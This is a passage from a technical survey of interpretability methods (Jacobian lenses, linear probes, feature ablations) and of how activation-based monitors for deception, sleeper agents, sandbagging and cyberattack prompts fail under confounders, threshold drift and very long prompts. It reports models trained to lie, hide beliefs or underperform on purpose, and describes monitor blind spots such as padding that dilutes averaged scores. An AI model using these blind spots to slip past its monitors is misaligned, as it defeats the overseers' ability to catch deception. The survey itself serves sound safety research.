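In the replication, the J-lens also did worse at predicting the tokens one to five places further on. This result is harder to dismiss, because the lens's average includes effects on later positions. It shows that the lens is a poor predictor of text in GPT-2. But the test didn't look for unstated intermediate concepts or change any activations, so it leaves open whether the lens would find such concepts there. GPT-2 may also be an unusually favourable case for the logit lens.

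Results on larger open models are more encouraging. A separate replication on Qwen 3.6 27B reproduced several of the original findings with a lens built from only 25 texts. Yan and colleagues built lenses for Qwen3-8B and scored them by how often an intermediate concept appeared among the top ten tokens, across all layers and positions. The standard lens averaged 18.7 over six tasks. Using only the 20% of position pairs with the largest Jacobians raised the score to 22.1. Using only the effect of each position on itself lowered it to 17.1, so later positions added fairly little in this model. Yan and colleagues didn't include a logit lens in the comparison, and they describe the work as still in progress.

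### Which directions survive the average

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, worked out which directions keep a large effect after averaging. For a direction v of length 1, the length of Jv is the product of three numbers:

length of Jv = magnitude × lag coherence × context coherence

Magnitude is the average size of the effect on the final activation. Lag coherence, which ranges from 0 to 1, measures whether the effect points the same way at successive later tokens. Context coherence, on the same scale, measures whether it points the same way in different texts.

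Suppose a small push along one direction always changes the final activation by (1, 0). The effect's magnitude and both coherences are 1, so their product is 1. A push along another direction changes the final activation by (10, 0) in half of the texts and (−10, 0) in the rest. The magnitude is 10, but the context coherence is 0, so the product is 0 and this direction contributes nothing to the lens. The product is also 0 if the effect alternates between (10, 0) and (−10, 0) from one token to the next, because the lag coherence is then 0.

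This helps explain why the J-lens often shows topics that persist over many tokens. When a prompt told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" ranked first at several layers in the middle of the word "crookedly". Averaging can also hide information about harm that the model uses in opposite ways in different contexts, which suggests a blind spot for monitoring.

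None of the three numbers depends on how much activations vary along v. Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction selected by the average can explain almost all of the activation variance or almost none. In the first section's toy model, for example, a J-lens direction for refusal would lie mostly along c, the coordinate that never varies on ordinary text. The small share of variance in the J-space is therefore consistent with the theory, but it doesn't show how well a lens direction would work as a detector.

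They tested the theory on artificial sequences driven by three hidden variables, using small two-layer transformers. As predicted, the lens ranked the variables by how long their influence lasted. When the variables differed in lag coherence, the ranking was correct in every training run at one layer and in all but one run at the other. Context coherence was less predictable. A variable that should have no context coherence in an ideal predictor had a high value in the transformers. They haven't yet tested these rankings in a large language model, where nobody knows the correct hidden variables in advance.

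### Concepts longer than one token

The J-lens has one direction per vocabulary token, so it has no single direction for a concept that takes several tokens to write. In the blackmail scenario, the list contained "black", and the reader had to guess the rest. "Prompt injection" appears as two separate words. The list also doesn't show how its words are related, so a reader who saw "user", "lie" and "assistant" couldn't tell who was lying to whom.

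Gurnee and colleagues tried to solve the first problem with a "template lens". For each of about 12,700 common words, they had Claude write passages that end just before the word would naturally appear. They averaged the activations at the last position, subtracted the average for all other words, and multiplied the result by the inverse covariance matrix. This gives an activation-derived direction, the same linear discriminant as in the second section except for a small constant added to the variances.

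The template lens can identify "blackmail" and "photosynthesis" as whole words. Its performance stayed roughly constant for concepts between one and four tokens long, while the J-lens became much worse as length increased. The two lenses were about equally good at finding and swapping single-token intermediate concepts, with small differences in each direction.

The template lens, which uses activations from just before the relevant word and corrects for their covariance, changes answers about as well as the J-lens. The mean difference in the previous section steered poorly, but its activations came from after the model had read the word. How well a direction works for intervention can therefore depend on where its activations come from and how researchers process them, as well as on whether the calculation uses derivatives.

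The template lens shares a weakness with the tuned lens. Both sometimes show the final answer at layers where the J-lens still shows an intermediate step. Some words appear near the top of the template lens's list on many unrelated texts, and the researchers removed them. Someone has to choose the vocabulary in advance, and each new word requires a few hundred runs of the model.

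## Does the model use what a probe reads?

The J-lens experiments split concept vectors into a small part that strongly affected the model's answers and a much larger part that had little effect of its own. Hewitt and Liang (2019) had raised a similar doubt about probes in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. A probe can reach high accuracy by learning the task from its training data, whether or not the network represents the property. Their control task gives every word a random label, which stays the same wherever the word appears, so a probe can only succeed by memorising words. On activations from ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe predicted parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and the random labels with 71.2%. A small neural network reached 97.3% and 92.8%, so its success with parts of speech is much weaker evidence that ELMo represents them.

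A control task can't show whether the network uses the information. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Amnesic Probing* by erasing information from BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words. They fitted a linear probe, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated this on what was left until no probe did clearly better than always guessing the most common label. Erasing part-of-speech information cut BERT's accuracy at predicting words from 94% to 62%, while removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 90%. A probe could tell with 85% accuracy whether a word began a phrase, but erasing that information didn't lower BERT's accuracy. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of erasure, although six is a small sample.

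Erasure can leave some of the property behind or damage other properties. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured both problems in BERT, using sentences where the verb has to agree with a singular or plural subject. No method was reliable at every layer. Switching the subject's number between singular and plural worked better than erasing it.

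### A truth probe split into features

Removing a whole direction doesn't show which parts of it matter. Tiwari and colleagues therefore split their truth probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into SAE features. They gave the model factual statements, told it to answer each one incorrectly with "True" or "False", and recorded its activation at layer 20 just before the answer. The probe separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. The SAE at that layer has 16,384 features, each with a fixed direction d and a strength f that depends on the text.

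They ranked the features in two ways:

probe alignment = |w·d|

gradient sensitivity = average of |g·d| over the statements

Here w is the probe's direction and g is the gradient of logit(True) − logit(False) with respect to the activation. If w and g were parallel for every statement, the two feature rankings would be identical. The two top-16 lists share 2 features, the top-100 lists share 12 and the top-200 lists share 22, compared with 0.02, 0.6 and 2.4 expected by chance. This overlap of about 12% is far above chance, but most features on each list are missing from the other.

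Tiwari and colleagues then removed 16 features at a time by subtracting f × d for each one, let the model continue, and counted how often its answer changed. To find 16 features on both lists, they had to look well beyond the top 16 of each. They also tried a selection method, described below, that takes the features' strengths into account.

| What they removed | Answers changed | Relative change in the probe's score |
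|---|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% | – |
| 16 features chosen using their strengths | 17.6% | 39.9% |
| 16 features on both lists | 12.1% | 4.9% |
| The probe's top 16 | 6.1% | 16.4% |
| The gradient's top 16 | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| 16 random features | 0.8% | 0.2% |

Each figure is an average over five runs of 600 statements, and the whole-direction figure comes from a separate set of runs. The model still output a valid "True" or "False" every time groups of features were removed.

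Removing the probe's top 16 features changed the probe's score more than three times as much as removing the features on both lists, but changed only half as many answers. It changed fewer answers even though it was the larger intervention, taking away 13.9% of the activation's length, against 5.7% for the shared features. Most of the probe's top features therefore affect its score but have little effect on the model's answer.

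The shared features had a smaller advantage when Tiwari and colleagues ranked features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. Shared features changed 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for the same number of features found only on the probe's list.

The changes also need careful interpretation, because the model was poor at following the instruction to lie. In one test of 800 statements, it answered "True" 710 times. Removing the shared features changed 86 of these answers (12%) to "False" and 4 of the "False" answers (4%) to "True". The difference in rates is real but much smaller than the difference in counts, which Tiwari and colleagues take as a sign that the features carry evidence for "True". The counts differ so much partly because the model had far more "True" answers to change. Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, so removing the features did not make the model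 more honest.

### Why the gradient's list fails too

A ranking based on the model's own output might seem certain to find the features it uses. The gradient's top 16 did no better than the probe's because the ranking leaves out how strongly each feature is active. As with attribution in the section on output gradients, the effect of removing a feature is roughly

change in the output = −f × (g·d)

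The ranking depends only on g·d, so a feature can come first even if its strength is zero on nearly every statement and removing it usually does nothing. In Gemma, the gradient ranking correlated only 0.07 with the features' average strength, so it could easily place rarely active features near the top.

The ranking also ignores signs. Removing one feature that raises the output by 3 and another that lowers it by 3 has no net effect, although both matter. When Tiwari and colleagues removed larger groups of shared features, the share of changed answers rose to 31% with 96 features, then fell to 10% with all 126, because the later features pushed the output in the opposite direction and partly cancelled the effect of the earlier ones. A gradient also describes only the effect of small changes, and removing a strong feature is a large change.

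The probe's ranking also leaves out strength. Tiwari and colleagues say the shared features give better results because they are both active and aligned with the probe, but neither list measures activity. Their kind of probe suggests another explanation. Its direction is a pattern, in the sense of the section on activation statistics, so features aligned with it lie along a direction in which activations differ between true and false statements. The gradient then picks out the features that affect the answer. Selecting features that appear on both lists is a crude substitute for multiplying the two quantities.

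The most effective group of features didn't need the model's gradient at all. To find it, Tiwari and colleagues gave each feature a weight between 0 and 1 and trained the weights so that the sum of

weight × f × (w·d)

reproduced the probe's score with as few features as possible. Only 3 of the resulting 16 were among the probe's original top 16. Removing them changed almost as many answers as removing the whole probe direction.

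So the experiment shows that neither w nor g alone identifies the features the model uses, because a feature's effect also depends on its strength. It doesn't show that probes find the wrong information, or that gradients are needed to correct them. Tiwari and colleagues did not test the natural gradient-based alternative, which would rank features by f × (g·d), keeping the sign.

Their results come from one model, one layer and one task. They tried to repeat the analysis with a probe for Qwen3-8B that detects code written to pass visible tests by cheating, but the SAE reconstruction preserved only 26% of the probe's score. Removing the 50 features that contributed most changed a third of the probe's predictions on reconstructed activations, but only 2% on the original ones. Most of what this probe detected lay outside the SAE's features, so removing features couldn't show whether the model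 used it.

### Detection and refusal at right angles

Another approach is to measure the angle between a direction that detects a behaviour and one that controls it. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) did this in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* for questions about things that don't exist, such as the capital of "Norlandia". Gemma-2-2B, a small chat model, made up answers to about 70% of these questions. Yet from layer 5 onwards, a linear probe separated 50 questions about invented things from 50 about real ones with an AUROC of 1.000. They scored each question with a probe fitted to the others, so the probe had not memorised the answers. It could still have relied on how the invented names look. But the output of a single attention head also separated obscure real things from well-known ones, which suggests that the activations reflect how familiar the model is with a subject.

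Galeone and colleagues built the control direction from the model's output matrix. They averaged the rows for words that tend to open a refusal ("No", "cannot", "doesn't", "I") and subtracted the average for words that tend to open an ordinary answer ("The", "Yes", "is", "It"). Apart from the final rescaling, this is the gradient of the difference between the two groups' average logits at the last layer, so it is a model-gradient direction, and computing it takes very little compute. But they added it at layers 20 to 25, where the exact gradient would also depend on the later layers.

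The refusal direction was nearly perpendicular to two detection directions. Its cosine was −0.06 with the first, the mean difference between invented and real things, and 0.12 with the second, computed from output rows for cautious openings such as "Unfortunately" minus those for confident ones such as "Paris". The two detection directions were also nearly perpendicular to each other, with a cosine of 0.11, although both separated the questions almost perfectly.

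The second comparison gave similar values in four models, between 0.12 and 0.20, and hardly changed between Gemma-2-2B's base and instruction-tuned versions. Galeone and colleagues treat this consistency as a sign of a general gap between detection and control. Their word lists suggest a simpler explanation, because three words appear in both directions. "I" has a positive weight in both, "The" has a negative weight in both, and "It" has a positive weight in one and a negative weight in the other. Each word has a weight of 1/5 in the detection direction and 1/4 in the refusal direction. If the rows for different words were all perpendicular and equally long, the cosine would be

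(1/20 + 1/20 − 1/20) / (√0.4 × √0.5) = 0.11

for any model. Real output rows are not perpendicular, so this can't account for the exact values, but a figure of 0.12 needs no special fact about hallucination. The cosine of −0.06 doesn't have this problem, since the mean difference involves no chosen words.

Steering by adding the mean difference made Gemma refuse less often and invent more answers. Adding the other detection direction reduced invented answers from about 70% to 40% and caused no refusals on 50 questions about real things. That direction therefore gave partial control, although the paper's title describes a failure of control.

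### Why the angle doesn't predict steerability

Galeone and colleagues rejected the cosine as a quick test of whether a detection direction will also steer the model, because it fails for a behaviour that is very easy to steer. When Gemma writes data in JSON, it surrounds the data with marks that set off a block of code. Adding the output row for an opening brace minus the row for these marks removed the marks from every answer, and the same direction also detected whether they would appear. But the mean difference between activations with and without the marks was almost perpendicular to this direction, so the cosine test would have wrongly suggested that the behaviour could not be steered.

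The angle didn't predict how models behave without steering, either. Llama-3.2-1B's angle was about as close to a right angle as Gemma's (its cosine was 0.20), but the model refused all the questions about invented things.

The first section's toy model shows that steering along a direction can work even when its cosine with the gradient is small. The model refuses when a + 5c is above zero, so its gradient is (1, 0, 5). The mean difference between harmful and harmless requests is (2, 2, 0). The cosine between the two is 0.14, an angle of 82 degrees. Steering along the mean difference still works because it changes a. The cosine is small only because the mean difference also includes b, which has no effect on refusal, and most of the gradient lies along c, which never varies.

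For a small push v, the change in the output is approximately

g·v = length of g × length of v × cosine

A small cosine between the gradient and v doesn't imply a small effect, because the cosine discards the lengths of both vectors. When v is the mean difference, its dot product with the gradient estimates how much the typical difference between the two classes changes the output. For large changes to the activations, this is only an estimate, so an intervention is needed to check it.

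Galeone and colleagues propose another distinction, based on whether the direction that controls a behaviour also detects it. The JSON direction detected the code marks almost perfectly, while the refusal direction separated invented from real things with an AUROC of only about 0.7. Two behaviours are too few to establish this distinction as a general rule.

They also tried to close the gap by rotating the second detection direction 15 degrees towards the refusal direction. Adding the rotated direction raised refusals from 40% to 73% on questions with obviously invented names, and from 13% to 60% on questions with plausible but false details. It caused one mistake among 55 questions about real things. However, this test compared the rotated direction only with no steering. In an earlier test on 20 invented things, the unrotated direction produced 17 refusals and the rotated one 18, so there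 is little evidence that the rotation itself helped.

### When removing and pushing disagree

Two interventions on the same direction can lead to opposite conclusions about whether the model uses it. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) used questions that contradict common sense, such as one set in a world where smoking prevents lung cancer. In eight models, a linear probe found the answer supported by the prompt at least 97% of the time, while the models' own yes-or-no answers were right only 35–53% of the time.

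Another experiment examined the main direction in which activations differ between matched questions with opposite answers. At layer 27 of Qwen2.5-7B, removing this direction eliminated 96% of the difference between the model's outputs for the two questions, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. The model therefore uses the direction by the usual erasure test, but moving the activation along it changed accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points.

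The first result is partly a consequence of the method. Ding and Zhang computed the direction from the differences between matched questions, so removing it makes the activations for the two questions more alike near the output. The second result could mean that the answer also depends on other directions. When they replaced the whole activation with one from a matched common-sense question, the model corrected 57% of 42 wrong answers. The direction may be part of a larger representation and have too little effect to change the answer by itself.

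A failed push is also weak evidence if the push is small. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) tested six Pythia models at eight points in their training. Probes had AUROCs of at least 0.99 from the earliest point, but pushing along their directions had no clear effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training point. Xun concludes that information becomes readable before it affects behaviour. However, the main test added a vector of length 1 in every model, regardless of how much the model's activations normally vary along the probe's direction. In a large model, this may be far smaller than the difference between the activations for two ordinary texts.

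As the first section explained, removing a direction may not change the behaviour if the network holds a second copy of the information. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) examines small networks that solve puzzles by repeated processing. On Sudoku and mazes, removing a probe's direction had about as little effect as removing a random one, while intervening on the network's whole state had much larger effects. The networks may not use the probe's direction, or they may also hold the same information along other directions.

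### Does a monitor need to detect a cause?

A direction that the model ignores could still be useful for monitoring if it is a reliable symptom of deception or harm. Barez and colleagues make this argument using sleeper agents, which are models trained to misbehave when a particular trigger appears. In earlier work, researchers built a detector by computing a mean difference from "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. The detector recognised triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 0.99, even though its training data contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour.

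That is strong evidence that detection doesn't require knowing how a model works, but weaker evidence that such detectors will work on other models. The activations with and without the trigger were so far apart that many directions could have separated them, and misbehaviour that develops without deliberate training may produce a smaller difference.

The usual reply is that a symptom and its cause can each occur without the other, as when a smoke alarm goes off for burnt toast or misses a fire that produces no smoke. In the toy model, b is a perfect symptom of harm on the original data, but no later layer uses it. Further training could change b without changing any of the model's answers, so training on those answers would do nothing to preserve it. Changing a would alter the model's refusals, and training that rewards correct refusals would tend to reverse the change. This is a reason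 to expect features the model uses to be more stable, provided the new training still rewards the same behaviour.

Evidence from interventions may not generalise beyond the prompts tested. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use refusal as an example in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. An intervention can establish that changing a layer's activations changes refusal on the tested prompts, but not that it will do so on a new jailbreak. Extending the result to a new jailbreak requires assumptions about which parts of the process stay the same, and those assumptions need separate evidence.

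In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) trained Gemma-2-9B to play a game in which the prompt gives it a secret value, 0 or 1. The training rewarded the model for telling an "ally" the true value and a "rival" the false one. In conversations with allies, the true value is always the same as the answer the model should give, so a probe fitted only to those conversations could represent either. In conversations with rivals, the model always lied, so the two were opposites. There, the probe's AUROC for the true value was 0.006, meaning that it ranked almost every pair of conversations with different secret values in the wrong order.

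The information was still in the activations, because a probe fitted to both kinds of conversation had an AUROC of 1.000 on them. Without that result, a monitor's operator might conclude that the model had learned to keep the truth out of its activations. The probe had about twice as many training examples, and it may have detected a stored copy of the prompt, which states the value.

This case also complicates the usual reply. The model is about to state the false value, so a feature that represents that value is probably closer to the cause of the answer than one that represents the truth. A probe that depends on this feature fails as a truth detector because it tracks what the model will say. Similarly, the jailbreak in the first section lowered the toy model's refusal score without making the request less harmful. A direction that helps cause the output is useful for predicting the output,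 but a monitor for harm or falsehood needs a direction that tracks harm or falsehood even when the model's answer doesn't.

Good results on familiar data can't establish that the model uses what a probe reads. Jayabahu tested two probes on Llama-3.1-8B, one fitted under the same instructions as the test and one fitted under different instructions. Both classified new conversations with allies perfectly. When rivals replaced the allies in those conversations, the probes' AUROCs were 0.080 and 0.986, respectively. Testing more conversations with allies could not have revealed this difference, because the true value and the expected answer agree in all of them.

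## How activation-derived directions fail under distribution shift

The expected answer in Jayabahu's game was a confounder, a property that accompanies the concept in the training data but is distinct from it. Training sets for monitors often contain a confounder, and directions from mean differences and linear probes capture it along with the concept.

### A confounder in the direction

Suppose the concept raises one activation coordinate by 2 and a confounder raises another by 3. In the training data, the confounder appears in exactly the texts that have the concept. Each coordinate also has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the model's later layers depend only on the first coordinate. The difference in mean activation between texts with and without the concept is (2, 3), which gives the confounder more weight than the concept. The linear discriminant points the same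 way, because the noise is equal and uncorrelated. More data of the same kind would only make the estimate of this direction more precise.

On the training data, the two classes' average scores along the mean-difference direction differ by 2 × 2 + 3 × 3 = 13, and the standard deviation within each class is √(2² + 3²) = 3.6. The formula in the section on activation statistics gives an AUROC of 0.99. The model-gradient direction, (1, 0), has a gap of 2, a standard deviation of 1 and an AUROC of 0.92. A researcher who compares the two on held-out training data will therefore choose the mean difference.

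The next table shows what happens when the confounder no longer tracks the concept. The last two columns are for the mean-difference direction with a threshold of 6.5, halfway between the two class averages in training.

| Texts with the confounder | AUROC, mean difference | AUROC, model gradient | Positives caught | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only those with the concept (training) | 0.99 | 0.92 | 96% | 4% |
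| None | 0.78 | 0.92 | 24% | 4% |
| All | 0.78 | 0.92 | 96% | 76% |
| A random half of each class | 0.68 | 0.92 | 60% | 40% |
| Only those without the concept | 0.16 | 0.92 | 24% | 76% |

The mean difference was safer in the earlier noise-correlation example, but it offers no protection here because the confounder changes the class averages. The gradient is stable only because this example assumes that the model ignores the confounder.

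The table shows two separate problems. The ranking gets worse, which lowers the AUROC, and the scores move relative to the threshold, which changes the false-positive rate. The AUROC is 0.78 both when all texts have the confounder and when none do, but the false-positive rate is 76% in one case and 4% in the other. An operator can correct the false-positive rate by scoring harmless texts from the new setting and moving the threshold, but this does not improve the ranking.

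A direction can also fail without a confounder when the model represents the concept differently in the new setting. Suppose false statements raise the first coordinate, while lies of omission raise a third. A direction fitted to false statements then has an AUROC of 0.5 on omissions, even though a probe fitted to omissions would work well. An AUROC far below 0.5, as in the last row of the table, suggests a reversed confounder instead, because a missing signal would leave the AUROC near 0.5.

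### Probes that detect the format

Researchers often take the texts with and without a concept from different sources, which can easily make format a confounder. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) fitted probes to distinguish deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning in Qwen3-14B. The 250 tasks of each type came from a different benchmark, and the abductive tasks offered two possible answers while the others offered four. At layer 32 of 40, the probe was 100% accurate. The researchers then removed from the activations everything that a linear regression could predict from the benchmark, number of options and response length. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing.

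This is weaker evidence than the paper's title suggests. Each benchmark corresponds to exactly one type of reasoning, so removing the differences between benchmarks also removes any real differences between types of reasoning. A linear probe's accuracy would have fallen to chance whether it had detected the benchmark or the type of reasoning. The study does show that perfect accuracy on such a dataset is not evidence that the model represents types of reasoning.

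A more decisive test changes the format while keeping the concept fixed. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) rewrote ordinary deployment prompts in the style of a benchmark, such as multiple-choice questions. A standard probe for evaluation awareness classified 94.5% of them as evaluations. A second probe, trained on data in which format did not predict whether a prompt was an evaluation, misclassified only 7.2%. It also recognised every evaluation written in a casual style.

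These results make one of Nguyen and colleagues' findings harder to interpret. Their mean-difference direction classified 100% of the prompts in an insider-trading test as evaluations, along with 94% in a sandbagging test (where a model underperforms on purpose) and 81% in a role-playing test. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the model may recognise these prompts as artificial. But they also noticed that prompts classified as tests were often more structured, and that mathematics questions from real users scored like tests, so a direction that detects format could produce the same high rates.

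Testing on a new topic doesn't reveal a format confounder if the format stays the same. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about one subject transferred to other subjects with an AUROC of 1.000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but every subject used the same template, and the paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned that surface structure. A high score on one new dataset can also mislead. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports a direction that scored 0.931 on one benchmark but had a median of 0.485 across four.

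### Deception probes and the instruction to deceive

The instruction in the training prompts may confound a widely used deception probe, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025). They gave a model the same factual statements under two instructions, one to act as an honest person and one to act as a deceptive person, and fitted a logistic regression to the activations at each token of the statement except the last five. Without the ending, the probe couldn't rely on whether the completed statement was true and would have to use signs of the model's intention.

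*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that the probe had AUROCs above 0.96 on datasets such as insider trading and sandbagging, which is strong transfer from such simple training data. But the probe sometimes raised alarms on completely honest responses, and later work found that it often flagged fiction and role-play.

Natarajan and colleagues applied the same recipe to Gemma-2-9B, and its AUROC averaged 0.689 across ten test datasets. It reached 0.984 on a dataset of straightforward lies the model was explicitly prompted to tell, but only 0.518 on sandbagging. On one part of MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to contradict what they know, it scored 0.374. Probes trained on examples from the test datasets reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the activations for those nine did contain the information needed for detection.

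von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for the confounders directly. They had models answer factual questions both as a normal assistant and as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. In this form, the prompt alone gives away which answers are false. So they also placed the assistant's true answer after the character's prompt, which left the two answers with identical prompts.

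Further tests target individual confounders. In the compliance test, the instruction is to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The right answer appears in round brackets, which breaks the instruction, while a wrong answer appears in square brackets. In the likelihood test, earlier examples reward wrong answers, which makes a wrong answer more probable than the right one. The table shows AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B. All the probes are linear and differ mainly in their training data.

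| Training data | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | Likelihood test | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.393 |
| True and false facts in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.105 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.141 |
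| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 0.032 |
| Facts, plus instructions to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

With separate prompts, all six probes seem to work. The first five reverse on the compliance test, possibly because they learned to equate honesty with following instructions. The last probe is von Klinski and colleagues' own. Its training data include questions where the model must answer falsely to obey, so compliance no longer correlates with truth. They designed those examples with the confounder tests in mind, so its perfect scores on those tests are unsurprising. The 0.976 on characters is better evidence, because the training data contained no such characters.

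The results also depend on what counts as a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie as any statement that contradicts what the model would say as a normal assistant, even if the character it is playing believes the statement. A flat-earther character's claim that the Earth is flat is a lie by that definition, but a probe for intent to deceive might reasonably not flag it.

### Which components transfer

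A probe can fail in a new setting because the information is missing there or because it uses the wrong direction. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, separated these possibilities using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and four of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' datasets. They trained a logistic probe on 231 role-play responses, 172 of them deceptive, using the average activation over each response at layer 15. They then applied it to three other settings:

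- **Insider trading, confirmation:** the model has hidden its use of inside information, and someone asks it to confirm that it used none. The AUROC was 0.874.
- **Insider trading, report:** the model, acting as a trader, decides whether to admit that it used inside information. The AUROC was 0.706.
- **Sandbagging:** the model has instructions to underperform on some tasks. The AUROC was 0.606.

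Probes trained on labelled examples from the new settings scored 0.94 and 0.95 on the insider-trading datasets and 0.87 on sandbagging. They used only the top 100 principal components of the role-play activations, so the information was present even in that small subspace.

Yoo and Skapars then searched for a smaller set of components on which the role-play probe would transfer. Starting from none, they repeatedly added the component that most improved the AUROC in the new setting, refitting the probe to the role-play data each time. The search stopped after 8 to 15 components on average. It raised the AUROC on held-out examples to 0.929 for insider-trading reports and 0.832 for sandbagging. Using the same number of components with the largest variance did much worse on both.

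The original probe's weights did not help identify these components. Of the 15 components it weighted most heavily, the search chose one for insider-trading reports, one for sandbagging and none for confirmations. Restricting the probe to its most heavily weighted components left its transfer about as poor as before. Ranking components by the weights of a probe trained on the new setting worked well for insider-trading reports, but gave an AUROC below 0.5 on sandbagging.

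The search needs labelled examples from the new setting, which an operator may not have. As an alternative, Yoo and Skapars gave GPT-5-mini the role-play texts that scored highest and lowest on each component. The model described how the two groups differed and rated from 1 to 10 how useful the component would be for detecting deception elsewhere. It rated no component above 6, and it rated 19 components 6 in each of two runs. One component rated 6 contrasted denial and deflection with giving details.

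A probe restricted to the 19 components reached 0.881 on insider-trading reports and 0.662 on sandbagging, closing 78% and 25% of the gap between the original probe and the search that used labels. The original probe did too well on confirmations for the comparison to be informative. Some useful components also received low ratings. One that contrasted talk of medical leave with talk of projects was rated only 3, although the search had selected it for two of the three settings.

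These results are good evidence that the original probe puts too much weight on features specific to role-play, but weaker evidence that a single set of components represents deception everywhere. The search chose entirely different components for the two insider-trading settings, so no component was chosen in all three settings.

Because the search uses labels from the new setting, it could also find an improvement even if the role-play weights were uninformative. If their signs were random, about half of the components that separate honest from deceptive responses in the new setting would still have the right sign, and the search could keep those. Repeating the search with shuffled role-play labels would show how much of the improvement comes from this. Selection by description avoids the problem because it uses no labels from the new setting, but its gain on sandbagging is small.

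### When the threshold drifts

*Beyond AUROC* (2026) uses the term "calibration transfer" for a threshold's ability to keep its intended false-positive rate on new harmless data. It warns that a threshold set on curated prompts may behave very differently on real users' conversations.

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) repeated a study by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues and found that the results were sensitive to how the threshold was set. The original study reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a false-positive rate of 1%. Its released code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, although the monitor judges a response by its average token score. With the threshold set from average scores, the share caught on the role-playing dataset fell to 73.2%.

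Cooney and colleagues also trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender, and deny it when asked. They kept only denials where the model's written reasoning revealed the hidden belief, as evidence that the denial was a lie. They refitted the probe to each model and set its threshold to flag 1% of responses to ordinary instructions.

The probe's median AUROC fell to 0.75, from 0.91 on lies that the same base models told when prompted. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest responses not flagged, fell from 0.85 to 0.52, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. If the scores in both classes were Gaussian with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.75 would allow a balanced accuracy of about 0.68 at the best threshold. By this rough estimate, worse ranking accounts for about half of the drop in balanced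 accuracy, and a badly placed threshold accounts for the rest.

Prompt length can cause similar problems in production. Kramár and colleagues trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks in short prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They chose each threshold on short prompts, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack. They then tested the probes on prompts padded with computer code. The harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

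| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms, short coding prompts | False alarms, long coding prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 13.6% |
| Attention-weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Sum of 20 separate maximums | 9.5% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 82.1% |
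| Highest attention-weighted average in a 10-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Attention-weighted average, trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |

Longer prompts worsen the weaknesses of averages and maximums described earlier. An attack of 100 tokens, each scoring 10, raises the average score by 1 in a 1,000-token prompt but by only about 0.001 in a 900,000-token prompt. If each harmless token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, a monitor using the maximum score would wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless 1,000-token prompts and 59% of harmless 900,000-token prompts.

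The two linear probes are trained in the same way and differ only in how they combine the token scores afterwards. The probe that averages the scores misses almost every long attack, while the other misses almost none. The direction therefore still responds to attacks in long prompts, but averaging hides the response. A confounder does not cause this failure, and a better direction would not fix it.

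Training on long prompts works but costs 22 times as much. The probe with 10-token windows performs similarly on long prompts after training only on short ones, but it misses 26% of attacks that develop over several turns of conversation and 42% of those that another model has disguised as stories. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend passing uncertain cases to a language model. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Gemini alone, although the margins of error were wide.

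### When the concept is represented differently

Models may not represent deception along a single direction. *Telling FIBS* (2026) argues for more varied data and more flexible probes, citing research in which different forms of deception had different representations or spread along many directions. Natarajan and colleagues tested this idea by training probes with many pairs of honest and dishonest instructions, including pairs for specific kinds of deception such as bluffing and concealment. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance across 2,000 probes, compared with 2.7% for the choice of layer.

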